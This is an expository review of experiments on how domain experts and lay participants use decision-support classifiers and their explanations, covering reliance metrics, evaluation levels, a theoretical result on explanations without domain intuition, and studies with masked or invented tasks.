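# Domain experts and lay participants in studies of decision-support classifiers

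## What these studies measure and what expertise could change

A decision-support classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, such as malignant, fraudulent or high risk, and shows the result to a person who makes the final decision. Developers build these tools for radiologists, fraud analysts, judges and social workers. These users are domain experts, which means they have training and practice in the kind of decision the classifier supports, but not necessarily any knowledge of artificial intelligence.

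Much of the research on how people use classifiers relies on lay participants, who have no training in the relevant domain. Researchers usually recruit them on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online jobs for pay. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the experiments of the preceding years and noted that many of the tasks call for domain expertise, yet "experts are seldom the subjects of study".

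External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings, such as whether a result from crowdworkers holds for a radiologist at work. In this case, it depends on whether expertise is a moderator, a characteristic with which the size or direction of an effect varies. A lay experiment can still show which of two interfaces is better for experts if expertise changes only the size of the effect, but if expertise reverses the direction, a hospital that follows the lay result will buy the worse interface.

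### A typical study, step by step

Researchers start with past cases whose right answer they know, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, or scans with a confirmed diagnosis. They run a classifier on these cases or make up its answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that seven used simulated models. Simulation lets researchers choose which cases the model gets wrong, but the invented errors may not resemble those of a real model.

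The participant sees a case and, in most designs, first answers it alone. The interface then shows the model's predicted label, sometimes with the model's confidence (an estimate of the chance that the label is right) and sometimes with an explanation, and the participant gives a final answer. An explanation is anything shown beside the label to justify it, such as highlighted features, a heat map over an image, similar past cases, or a sentence or two of text. Other participants work through the same cases with a different display or without the model, and the researchers compare the groups.

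*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of this design with non-disclosure agreements. Participants decided whether a claim about a contract was correct, spending at least 90 seconds on each case. Before their first answer, they could reveal the model's prediction, but only after a delay. They then saw the explanation and answered again, so a change between the two answers isolates what the explanation added. Neither highlighted text nor influential training examples improved on what people achieved with the prediction and its confidence. Some earlier experiments had compared explanations with only the predicted label, which is an easier baseline to beat.

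An unaided first answer helps researchers distinguish reliance on the model from independent agreement with it. A participant who ends with the same wrong label as the model may have followed it blindly or made the same mistake on her own. Researchers cannot infer reliance from cases where the first answer and the advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human's. When the two differ and one is right, researchers can see whether the participant kept or gave up her own correct answer, or accepted or rejected the model's correct advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer in at least one of their designs.

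The order of advice and assessment may itself affect the outcome. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies of clinicians, cites one study in which clinicians performed better when they received the advice before making their own assessment.

### Splitting accuracy into two rates

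Final accuracy mixes two behaviours. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the model gets right in which the user's final decision is also right. The catch rate is the share of cases the model gets wrong in which the user's final decision is nevertheless right. If q is the model's accuracy, then

accuracy = q × acceptance rate + (1 − q) × catch rate.

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In a task with two labels, the overreliance rate is one minus the catch rate, and the underreliance rate is one minus the acceptance rate. With more labels, a person can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, so the catch rate can be lower than the share of the model's errors that the person rejects.

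To see why the split matters, suppose the model is right in 80% of cases, and laypeople and experts each use it with and without an explanation.

| Invented example, q = 0.8 | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, label only | 0.95 | 0.15 | 79.0% |
| Laypeople, label and explanation | 0.98 | 0.10 | 80.4% |
| Experts, label only | 0.88 | 0.60 | 82.4% |
| Experts, label and explanation | 0.90 | 0.45 | 81.0% |

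The explanation makes both groups follow the model more. Laypeople gain 2.4 points of accuracy on the cases the model gets right and lose only 1.0 point on its errors, because they caught few errors to begin with. Experts gain 1.6 points and lose 3.0. A team that tested only laypeople would recommend an explanation that makes experts less accurate.

Whether an explanation helps or harms depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the people using it. With the same rates, the explanation would help these experts if the model were right more than about 88% of the time, and it would harm these laypeople if the model were right less than 62.5% of the time. Two experiments can therefore get opposite results for an explanation merely because one team had a more accurate classifier.

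The example is also relevant to complementarity, which occurs when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. The model alone scores 80%. The laypeople score higher than that only with the explanation, and the experts do so in both conditions. To establish complementarity, the researchers would still need to know each group's accuracy without the model.

If a person never abandons an answer that the model shares, her catch rate is the share of the model's errors that she gets right alone, multiplied by the share of those right answers that she keeps after seeing the wrong label. The experts' 0.60 could be 0.75 × 0.80, and the explanation could lower it to 0.45 (0.75 × 0.60) by leading them to keep fewer of their right answers, without changing what they know. Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues (2023) with the measures that capture this. Relative self-reliance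 is the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they correct after right advice.

How often people follow a model is, by itself, a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. According to the bounds in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who follow a model in two thirds of cases, when the model is right in two thirds, can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% accurate, depending on whether they override its right answers or its wrong ones. Yet only 13 of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed analysed right and wrong advice separately.

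### Domain expertise, task skill and knowledge of AI

Domain expertise comes from training and practice in a field. Task skill is narrower. It is how accurate a person is, unaided, on a study's cases when using the materials provided. People with domain expertise usually have task skill too, but not always. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which human judgement determines the right answer, such as recognising an object in a picture, from tasks in which an outside process determines it, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another offence. People perform close to chance on some tasks of the second kind, including deception detection. A judge with long experience of defendants may therefore not predict rearrest better than a crowdworker does.

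Knowledge of AI is separate from domain expertise. A cardiologist may not know how a heat map is produced, and a crowdworker may be a programmer. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) therefore argues that researchers should ask participants about their technical background before generalising to lay users. It is unclear whether such knowledge helps. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which familiarity with AI had no effect on clinicians' performance and another in which it harmed performance.

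Researchers often don't report what participants knew. Of the 121 explainability studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 57 reported participants' knowledge of the domain and 34 reported their knowledge of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) attributes many of the contradictions in this literature to differences in participants' knowledge, and recommends reporting domain, AI and data-analysis expertise separately. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the survey cites only one direct comparison of domain experts with crowdworkers to support it.

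Studies also differ in whom they count as an expert. Jackson and colleagues included only studies of health professionals, so their "nonexperts" are often residents (physicians still in training) or doctors outside the relevant specialty. When these nonexperts gain more from a classifier than specialists do, the result is weak evidence about people with no medical training.

### Routes by which expertise could act

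The most obvious way expertise could help is by letting a person judge the case independently first. She can then compare her answer with the model's and catch more of its errors, provided that she does not err on the same cases.

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 effects and compared human and AI together with the better of the two alone. On average, the combination was worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It was better by 0.46 where the human alone outperformed the AI, and worse by 0.54 where the AI alone outperformed the human. But weaker performers gained more when the combination was compared with the person's own unaided performance. The gain was 0.74 where the AI was better alone and 0.40 where the human was. The same data can therefore show experts benefiting more or less than others, depending on the baseline.

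*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, likewise finds that the relative strength of human and AI best predicts whether people perform better with AI than without it. It also reports that crowdworkers tended to benefit less than other participants. If crowdworkers are weaker at the tasks, they have more room to improve and would be expected to benefit more, so attention, motivation or the choice of task may partly explain the result. The comparison is between experiments that differ in many ways, and the other participants were not necessarily experts.

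Expertise could also help people check the model's reasons. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe how an explanation can expose an error when its content looks illogical, contradicts itself, or conflicts with what the person already knows. Anyone attentive can spot a contradiction, but spotting a conflict with the facts takes domain knowledge, meaning what a person knows about the cases apart from what the study or the model provides. Researchers can prevent participants from using domain knowledge by changing a task's names or content, which makes it a masked task. One team masked an income-prediction task by hiding the feature names. The check can also fail, and Jackson and colleagues count three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

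Confidence works differently, because a confident person may discount advice without examining it. That raises the catch rate but lowers the acceptance rate, and the formula above gives the net effect. Of ten clinical studies in the same review, five found that experts followed the model less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. Nine studies found similar performance gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Mixed results would be expected if discounting advice helps or hurts depending on how good the clinician is relative to the model.

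Finally, an expert at work may have information that the model lacks. A physician can examine the patient, and a social worker can telephone the school. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) imagined a collection of test cases in which the model has the patient's record but only the clinician has certain current features. An experiment that gives participants only the model's inputs removes this advantage, so it can understate the model errors that experts catch in practice, even when every participant is an expert.

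### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the scheme that many researchers use to describe how close a test comes to real use. They wrote about explanations, but the scheme fits decision support in general.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include here experts who do a simpler or partial version of the task, since more experts are willing to take part in a shorter session. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to alter the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and measures a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

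Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that an evaluation should match the claim it supports, so a claim about a particular application needs a test in that application or with a closely related task. They left open what a simplified task must preserve for its results to apply to the real one, but suggested that expertise might matter. They expected experts to organise information in different units from novices, and perhaps to prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

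The scheme pairs certain participants with certain tasks, but many experiments combine them differently. For example, crowdworkers who assess the records of real defendants do a realistic task but are not its real users. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues restate application-grounded evaluation as humans doing realistic tasks, with no condition on who the humans are. Under that wording, a study can count as application-grounded without including any domain experts. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, instead treat the levels as stages. Researchers first narrow down the candidate explanations with inexpensive tests, including tests on a machine-learning model trained to stand in for the user, and involve real users only at the end.

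### How often the participants are laypeople

Most work on explanations doesn't test them with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could identify a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This search misses papers that mention their participants only in the main text, but the researchers note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

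Participants in quantitative studies are mostly laypeople. Raees and Papangelis found lay users or crowdworkers in 20 of their 22 experiments, with an average sample of about 309. Half of the 22 papers acknowledged recruiting such participants, or using tasks remote from their expertise, as a limitation. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a larger survey by Peters and colleagues, in which 110 quantitative studies (87%) targeted lay users and six (5%) targeted only technology or domain experts. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) puts laypeople at 61.8% or more and domain experts at 8.8% among studies of heat maps over images.

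Other reviews report quite different shares of expert participants. In *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), 46.7% of the publications involved domain experts. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found users with formal medical knowledge in 75 of the 82 studies it covered. The difference is due partly to subject matter and partly to method, since the survey by Peters and colleagues found lay users in only a minority of qualitative studies. Researchers seem more willing to interview experts than to run large experiments on them.

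Researchers use lay participants for practical reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that lay participants come from a bigger pool and cost less. Experts are scarce, and Suh and colleagues add that experts who had no hand in building the tool are even scarcer; some of the papers they read had only two or three. When Chen, Talwalkar and their collaborators tested explanations on fraud analysts, the analysts had to take time from their regular work. Public datasets also influence who takes part. Lai and colleagues noted that the availability of court records has drawn many researchers to predicting reoffending, whether or not they have access to judges.

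Small samples are most damaging in fields such as healthcare, where expertise should matter most. The healthcare studies averaged 34.5 participants. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 decision-makers, and they rejected 222 papers for having fewer and kept 45. Researchers can measure the catch rate only on cases the model gets wrong. If each participant judges 20 cases and the model is right in 80% of them, each participant sees four errors. A crowd of 309 then makes about 1,240 decisions on wrong advice, while 34.5 clinicians make 138. If the catch rate is near one half and all participants are in a single condition, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the crowd and about 8 for the clinicians. Both margins widen if the researchers divide participants between conditions or account for the similarity among each person's decisions.

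## Income prediction with the feature names hidden

Researchers who can't recruit enough experts can study domain knowledge by preventing laypeople from using theirs. Chen, Feng and colleagues did this in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), using an income-prediction task. Some participants saw each person's age and education, and others saw the same facts labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Both groups were laypeople from the same platform, so the comparison avoids most of the other differences between experts and crowdworkers, such as pay and motivation.

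The paper also contains a mathematical argument for a stronger claim, that a user who knows nothing about the domain cannot use an explanation to find a classifier's errors. If that is right, an explanation that fails with laypeople in an unfamiliar domain may still work for experts.

### The quantities in the argument

Let X be a case, such as a person's profile, and let f be the function that gives every case its true label, Y = f(X). The classifier is another function, g, and its predicted label is Ŷ = g(X). The model's error is

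z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise.

Z is the value of z for the current case. With two labels, anyone who knows Ŷ and Z also knows Y. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a transaction is fraudulent, the transaction is legitimate.

A person estimates three quantities: the true label (Yᴴ), the model's prediction (Ŷᴴ), and whether the model is wrong (Zᴴ). These estimates depend on H, which Chen and colleagues call task-specific human intuitions. H is close to domain knowledge. It includes a physician's knowledge of where the prostate lies and a judge's belief that older defendants reoffend less, but not general abilities such as telling the colours of a heat map apart. The intuitions in H may be false.

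Chen and colleagues call tasks emulation tasks when people already know the right answer, so that Yᴴ = Y, and discovery tasks when people don't know it perfectly, as in predicting reoffending. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree, and most expert work, such as reading scans, would fall between the two.

### Two theorems and an alien

An explanation E is the output of a function e(g) applied to X. One common method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around one case to estimate how much each feature contributed to the label. It has access to the classifier and the case but not to f.

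Theorem 1 applies when a person doesn't see the predicted label. An explanation made from g alone can increase the correlation between Ŷᴴ and Ŷ, so it can help her guess the model's prediction.

Theorem 2 covers a person who sees the label. Without assumptions about H, the explanation cannot increase the correlation between Yᴴ and Y, or between Zᴴ and Z, beyond what the label alone achieves. Complementarity is therefore impossible in discovery tasks without such assumptions (Corollary 2.1).

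The proof rests on conditional independence. Once g and X are fixed, so is E, and therefore

P(Y, Z | X, g, E) = P(Y, Z | X, g).

The explanation adds no information about the true label or the model's error beyond what the case and the model already contain. Chen and colleagues also assume that the predicted label Ŷ is the best prediction the model g can make for the case X. A person with no intuitions about the task then does best by following every predicted label. Her acceptance rate is 1, her catch rate is 0, and her accuracy equals the model's.

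Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts human texts by topic without understanding any human language. The model labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string with sports, as Theorem 1 allows, but can't judge whether the label is right because it can't tell whether basketball is a sport.

Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that let a human reader connect a model's explanation to its error. Intuitions about relevance concern which features should matter, so a judge may distrust a prediction of reoffending that relies on race. Intuitions about mechanism concern the direction of a feature's effect, so a judge who believes that education lowers the risk of reoffending may distrust a high-risk label that the model bases on a defendant's long education.

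Either kind of intuition can mislead. Chen and colleagues use the word "Chicago" in a model that detects fake hotel reviews as an example of a feature that people would consider irrelevant, and so a sign of a likely error. But they also explain that the word is a useful clue, because the hotels in the dataset were in Chicago and people who invent reviews tend to give fewer specific details about places. A user who rejected every label based on "Chicago" would reject good predictions. She can also learn the connection from an explanation, which Chen and colleagues call expanding human intuitions.

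### How far the assumptions hold

The independence in the proof applies to someone who has all of g as well as X, whereas a real user sees a single label. A confidence score computed from g can therefore tell her something new about Z. The score still wouldn't make her more accurate in a two-label task. Overriding the model helps only in cases where

P(Y = Ŷ | Ŷ, E) < 1/2,

and if g already gives its best prediction, no explanation made from g can pick out such cases. Without domain knowledge, she could pass risky cases to someone better qualified, but she could not decide them better herself. Theorem 2 is thus more convincing as a claim about final decisions than as a claim about noticing which labels are doubtful.

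The assumption that g gives its best prediction can fail. A hospital may use a classifier on patients unlike those in its training data, and the classifier may then be wrong more often than right for some recognisable group. A user who later learned the true diagnoses could notice this and reverse the predictions for that group without understanding the medicine. The main argument excludes such learning by holding the user's understanding fixed. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues let that understanding change over time and conclude that a user who sees more predictions learns nothing about f or z beyond what g contains. This extension does not cover users who receive the true answers.

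Some explanations use information from f as well as g, such as a display of similar past cases with their true labels. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information, for instance by telling users that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

The proof also assumes that people use all the information available to them rationally. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, examined what this implies for an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the features, the prediction and the true state vary together. Let R be the expected payoff of her best decision, given the information in brackets. Guo and her co-workers proved that

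R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ),

so the explanation is worth nothing to her. If she sees every feature that the model uses, the prediction is worth nothing either. Explanations are therefore useless both to the alien, who knows nothing about the domain, and to an ideal expert, who extracts everything from the case itself. They can help people in between, who know enough to judge a reason but might not have found it unaided. Real experts belong in this group, and so do laypeople in familiar domains.

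Unlike the alien, real laypeople also don't follow every label, so an explanation can raise their accuracy without helping them find errors, merely by making them follow an accurate model more often. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the available gain over guessing. A heat map of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlights can't show where a model errs, so they may have worked by making people more willing to accept its advice.

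### The experiment

Chen and colleagues recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant judged whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves instead of using a real classifier, so that they could control how well these fitted participants' beliefs.

Every profile described either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 with a middle-school education, so education and age supported opposite predictions. The interface showed one of two possible income predictions and named either education or age as the basis for it. Each participant saw one example of each of the eight combinations of profile type, prediction and explanation.

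The 136 participants in the named group saw features labelled "age" and "education". The other 106 saw "feature A" and "feature B", with values between 0 and 1. For example, a 25-year-old with a master's degree had 0.85 on A and 0.13 on B. When asked before starting, 70 participants in the named group said they believed that income rises with both education and age and that education is the better indicator. The other 66 did not hold all of these beliefs, so the researchers could not assume what participants thought even in this everyday domain.

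Participants who saw the feature names agreed with the model in 54.32% of cases, and those who didn't agreed in 70.64% (t = 7.29, p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues interpret the higher agreement as overreliance by people who lack the intuitions to judge a prediction. They present the experiment as support for the idea that assumptions about intuition can predict when an explanation will matter, not as a direct test of their theorems.

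### Agreement in each type of case

The averages combine cases in which participants behaved very differently. For the group that did not see the feature names, the appendix lists agreement rates for the eight cases that average 45%, but the main text reports 70.64%. The listed values match the standard deviations of yes-or-no answers from 106 people. Converting them back to agreement counts gives between 66 and 86 per case, and an average rate of exactly 70.64%. The last column of this table uses these reconstructed figures. The figures for the group that saw the names fit the 70 people who held the assumed beliefs.

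| Prediction | Feature given as the reason | Does the reason's value fit the prediction? | Agreement, names shown (70 people) | Agreement, names hidden (106 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What education suggests | Education | Yes | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| What education suggests | Age | No | 83.6% | 62.7% |
| The opposite | Age | Yes | 25.0% | 79.7% |
| The opposite | Education | No | 22.1% | 64.6% |

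The top two rows have the same predictions and differ only in the explanation. With names shown, agreement was 7 points higher when the explanation pointed to education, the feature these participants considered more important (p = 0.017). Chen and colleagues single out this comparison as a test of the explanation's effect. The much larger gaps between the top and bottom rows could arise even if participants ignored the explanations and disagreed with the predictions.

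The predictions are also the same in the bottom two rows. Agreement with the surprising label was only 3 points higher when the explanation gave a plausible reason than when it gave an implausible one. The plausible reason was youth, which could have persuaded people to accept the label because it can explain a low income even in someone with a master's degree. People who knew what the features meant relied mainly on their own view of the answer.

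Participants who couldn't see the feature names still had some expectations. They agreed in about 78% of cases when a high value went with a high income prediction or a low value with a low one, and in about 64% when one was high and the other low. They seem to have assumed that more of an unknown feature means a higher income. But they had no view on which feature should matter. Chen and colleagues had expected this, writing that participants would have limited intuitions, "especially on relevance".

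Across all the cases, agreement differed by 14 points between fitting and unfitting reasons when the names were hidden, but by only 5 points when the 70 participants could see the names. The paper does not test this difference. If it is real, a masked task can exaggerate the influence of explanations, because participants have little other information to use. Participants who could not see the names rejected 29% of the labels, whereas the alien's best policy was to accept every one.

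### What the agreement rates leave open

Agreement was higher overall without feature names, but this result depends on how many predictions the researchers designed to conflict with people's beliefs. In the half of cases where predictions fitted these beliefs, agreement was 87% with names and 69% without. In the other half, where predictions conflicted with them, it was 24% with names and 72% without.

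A real classifier might contradict its users much less often. If its predictions matched their beliefs in more than about 73% of cases, the same agreement rates would produce higher overall agreement with the feature names shown than with them hidden. The experiment therefore better supports the narrower conclusion that people without domain knowledge are less likely to reject the predictions that informed people find implausible. It does not establish that they generally follow a model more.

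The study can't show whether this makes their decisions worse, because Chen and colleagues report no true incomes for the profiles they constructed. Without them, nobody can calculate an acceptance rate or a catch rate, and calling the result overreliance assumes that the rejected predictions were wrong. If the 70 participants' beliefs were right for every profile, the model would be right half the time, and final accuracy would be 82% with names and 48% without. If their beliefs were always wrong, accuracy would be 18% with names and 52% without. The second case is extreme, but some of their beliefs may have been wrong, since a 24-year-old who has just finished a master's degree may well earn less than $50,000.

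The two groups also received different instructions. The named group read that the model used age, education and many other factors, which gave them a possible reason to accept a prediction that looked wrong. The other group read that a neural network had combined age, education and many other factors into features A and B, and that the model based its prediction on these two. They may have thought they were seeing everything the model used, or that the features were too technical to question. The named group had also just answered questions about how age and education relate to income, which may have made them more likely to apply those beliefs. The instructions and the earlier questions may partly explain the difference in agreement.

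All of the participants were laypeople, and hiding the feature names kept them from using common knowledge about work and pay. A fraud analyst knows far more about transactions than most people know about incomes, and she has learned some of it by finding out when she was wrong. Her beliefs should be a better guide to a model's errors, although training can also make someone more confident in a false belief. Other researchers have used invented tasks or unfamiliar numerals to keep participants from relying on what they know, and one team did the same with physicians by asking them about a fictitious disease.

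### Income prediction with a real model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used an income task with named features and a working classifier. They asked 26 participants to think aloud while using a model. Half predicted incomes from census profiles with nine attributes, including occupation and weekly hours, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Neither task required specialist training, but the participants were well educated, and 42% considered themselves machine learning experts.

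Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with the model's predictions. The researchers chose ten cases that the model got right and six that it got wrong. For half the cases, participants saw how much each feature had contributed to the label, calculated with LIME. For the other half, they saw the two most similar training cases, with the model's predictions and the true labels.

The LIME explanations did not improve on participants' unaided accuracy, and they increased overreliance. The similar cases reduced overreliance and helped participants do better than either they or the model did alone. Theorem 2 would predict this if participants lacked useful intuitions about the features, because LIME uses only g, while true labels carry information about f. Copying the true label of the nearest similar case would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions,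 so participants still had to judge how far each comparison applied.

The sample was small and the quantitative analysis was exploratory. The team also suggests that the difference arose because coloured highlights drew people's attention away from the biographies before they had formed a view, whereas people could easily leave the similar cases until later.

The recordings show how knowledge affected individual decisions. One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Another, who knew little about the occupation in a profile, studied the explanation for a long time, found nothing unbelievable in it, and accepted the model's answer. In general, participants who were less sure of the answer examined the explanations more closely, then tended to defer to the model if they found no evidence of an error. Since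 they deferred after careful study, paying crowdworkers more to concentrate would not necessarily reduce this deference.

Both participants could read every feature name. A person can therefore have useful domain knowledge for one case and almost none for the next within a single task. A crowdworker who reads "adenocarcinoma" in a pathology report may understand it little better than "feature A", although nobody has masked the term.

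## Invented tasks and unfamiliar numerals

Chen and colleagues masked the income task mildly, by hiding the names of two features. Other researchers invent the whole domain. In their experiments, participants recommend medicines for aliens, feed imaginary animals or judge which features a classifier uses to sort creatures made of blocks. The researchers have good reasons for using such odd tasks to study tools for physicians and fraud analysts.

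### Why researchers remove prior knowledge

Suppose a team uses pictures of common birds to test whether a heat map helps people understand an image classifier. Participants can name many of the birds themselves, and an accurate classifier usually gives the true label, so they can predict its answers without looking at the heat map. A useless explanation can therefore look adequate in such a study. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with images in which people often succeeded even though the heat maps highlighted the wrong places.

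Participants also differ in what they know, as they did in the income task. Random assignment prevents these differences from systematically favouring one group, but they still add noise. Researchers who can't measure participants' beliefs also can't tell how those beliefs affect the use of an explanation. Baer and colleagues cite the theorem on explanations without intuitions as a reason to use a task in which nobody has relevant intuitions, so that everyone starts as a novice.

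Invented domains also give researchers control that no hospital dataset allows. A team that generates its own data can know which features determine the right answer and can make an explanation wrong by a chosen amount. Participants can learn an invented domain in minutes, whereas radiologists train for years. One team that built an artificial image task ran its pilot studies and two experiments for about £5,000.

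### Aliens, block animals and balanced errors

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, invented two domains in which a machine-learning system recommends meals or medicines to aliens. The explanation for a medicine was a short list of rules linking symptoms to classes of drug. Participants used the rules to work out what the system would recommend, to check a given recommendation, or to decide whether the recommendation would change if one symptom changed. Each question concerned a new alien, so nothing learned about one patient applied to the next. An on-screen dictionary listed the drugs in each class.

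The team recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who remained after practice questions and other checks. New concepts defined within the rules slowed people down most, each adding about six seconds to the time taken to answer correctly, compared with about one second for each extra line. Repeating terms had no significant effect on speed, and none of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy.

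The results for meals and medicines agreed closely. Of 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both. The apparent stakes of the decision therefore mattered little. But the two domains had the same logical structure, and no experts took part in either. Physicians already know the concept "antibiotic", so expertise might remove the largest negative effect in the experiment. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity with a concept changes its effect.

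*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced the Alien Zoo, a game in which participants choose plants for a pack of imaginary animals over 12 rounds and try to learn from the results which combinations make the pack grow. One group saw a summary of its past choices. The other also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result. Here, they showed a choice of plants that would have worked better. In the first experiment, with 39 people after quality checks, everyone started with 20 animals. By the last round, nobody without explanations had more than the minimum of two, while packs grew in the group with explanations. Participants given explanations also did better in a second experiment, which used a simpler rule. Kuhl and colleagues nevertheless call generalisation to other tasks and user groups "extremely limited".

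Researchers can use artificial images to teach participants a visual skill. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. The team wanted people to "become experts within a few minutes of training", and taught them with short videos. They also linked colour and block shape to the kind of animal in the data used to train the classifier, so that it would learn to use them. Participants were then asked which of five attributes the classifier used.

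In the main study, 192 crowdworkers with academic degrees remained after exclusions. People who saw a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output were right 80.8% of the time. Those who saw counterfactual images, which gradually change an animal and the model's answer with it, were right 84.5% of the time, which was not significantly more. Those who saw highlighted "concepts", meaning patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network, were right only about 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. This failure may carry over to experts, because a radiologist could face the same ambiguity in a heat map over a scan, and her knowledge of anatomy would resolve it only if it ruled out all but one interpretation.

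Plumb and colleagues instead gave features abstract names, much as in the income task. Renaming features can leave the underlying data unchanged but may make a task dull. Kuhl and colleagues mention an experiment by Lim and colleagues with features called A, B and C, in which what-if explanations gave people no advantage. They suggest that their own participants did better partly because they had an engaging goal and could try things out.

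Colin and colleagues kept recognisable images but changed which cases they selected. Their participants studied a model's answers with heat maps and then predicted its answers to new images. If half of the model's answers are wrong, a participant who always names the true class will predict only half of them correctly, so knowing the true class no longer raises the score. A classifier with such an error rate would be useless at work, so this design can't show how people behave when errors are rare.

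### Tasks in which the model defines the right answer

According to Baer and colleagues, Colin's team found no clear link between how accurately a heat map reflected the model and how well people predicted the model's answers. The heat maps came from different methods and also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden a link. Baer and colleagues therefore varied only the accuracy of the heat maps.

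In one study, 200 participants saw curves with random fluctuations. A peak or valley added somewhere along each curve determined its class. A heat map highlighted a stretch of the curve that overlapped with this feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted a simulated AI's label for 20 more. They were right in 69.0% of cases with 100% overlap, 62.5% with 85%, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The 70% and 55% groups did significantly worse than the 100% group, but the comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive. Some participants scored near chance even with 100% overlap.

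Baer and colleagues argue that explanations that cannot help people predict a model in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice, but this is doubtful for experts. The heat map showed participants where to look, and they had only 20 cases in which to discover what to look for. A cardiologist already knows which shapes in a heart trace matter, so she could use a highlight that teaches a layperson nothing. She may also be harder to mislead. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues cite, incorrect explanations reduced accuracy at identifying birds, particularly among non-experts.

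In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used a fictional clinic for aliens to test whether simulated users could predict which explanations suit real users. The simulated users were small decision trees. The real participants diagnosed aliens, judged whether a risk score had gone up or down, or checked whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait. For the last task, the explanations most faithful to the decision rule worked best.

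Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. The simulations had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven of these held among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half of each condition, and none of the 17 was reversed. The figure of 13 is weak evidence because it rests on about five people per condition, and selecting people by their scores makes each group look more uniform than it is. To keep differences in trust in AI from affecting the results, the team left out all mention of AI and presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", so the study can't show when people defer to a machine.

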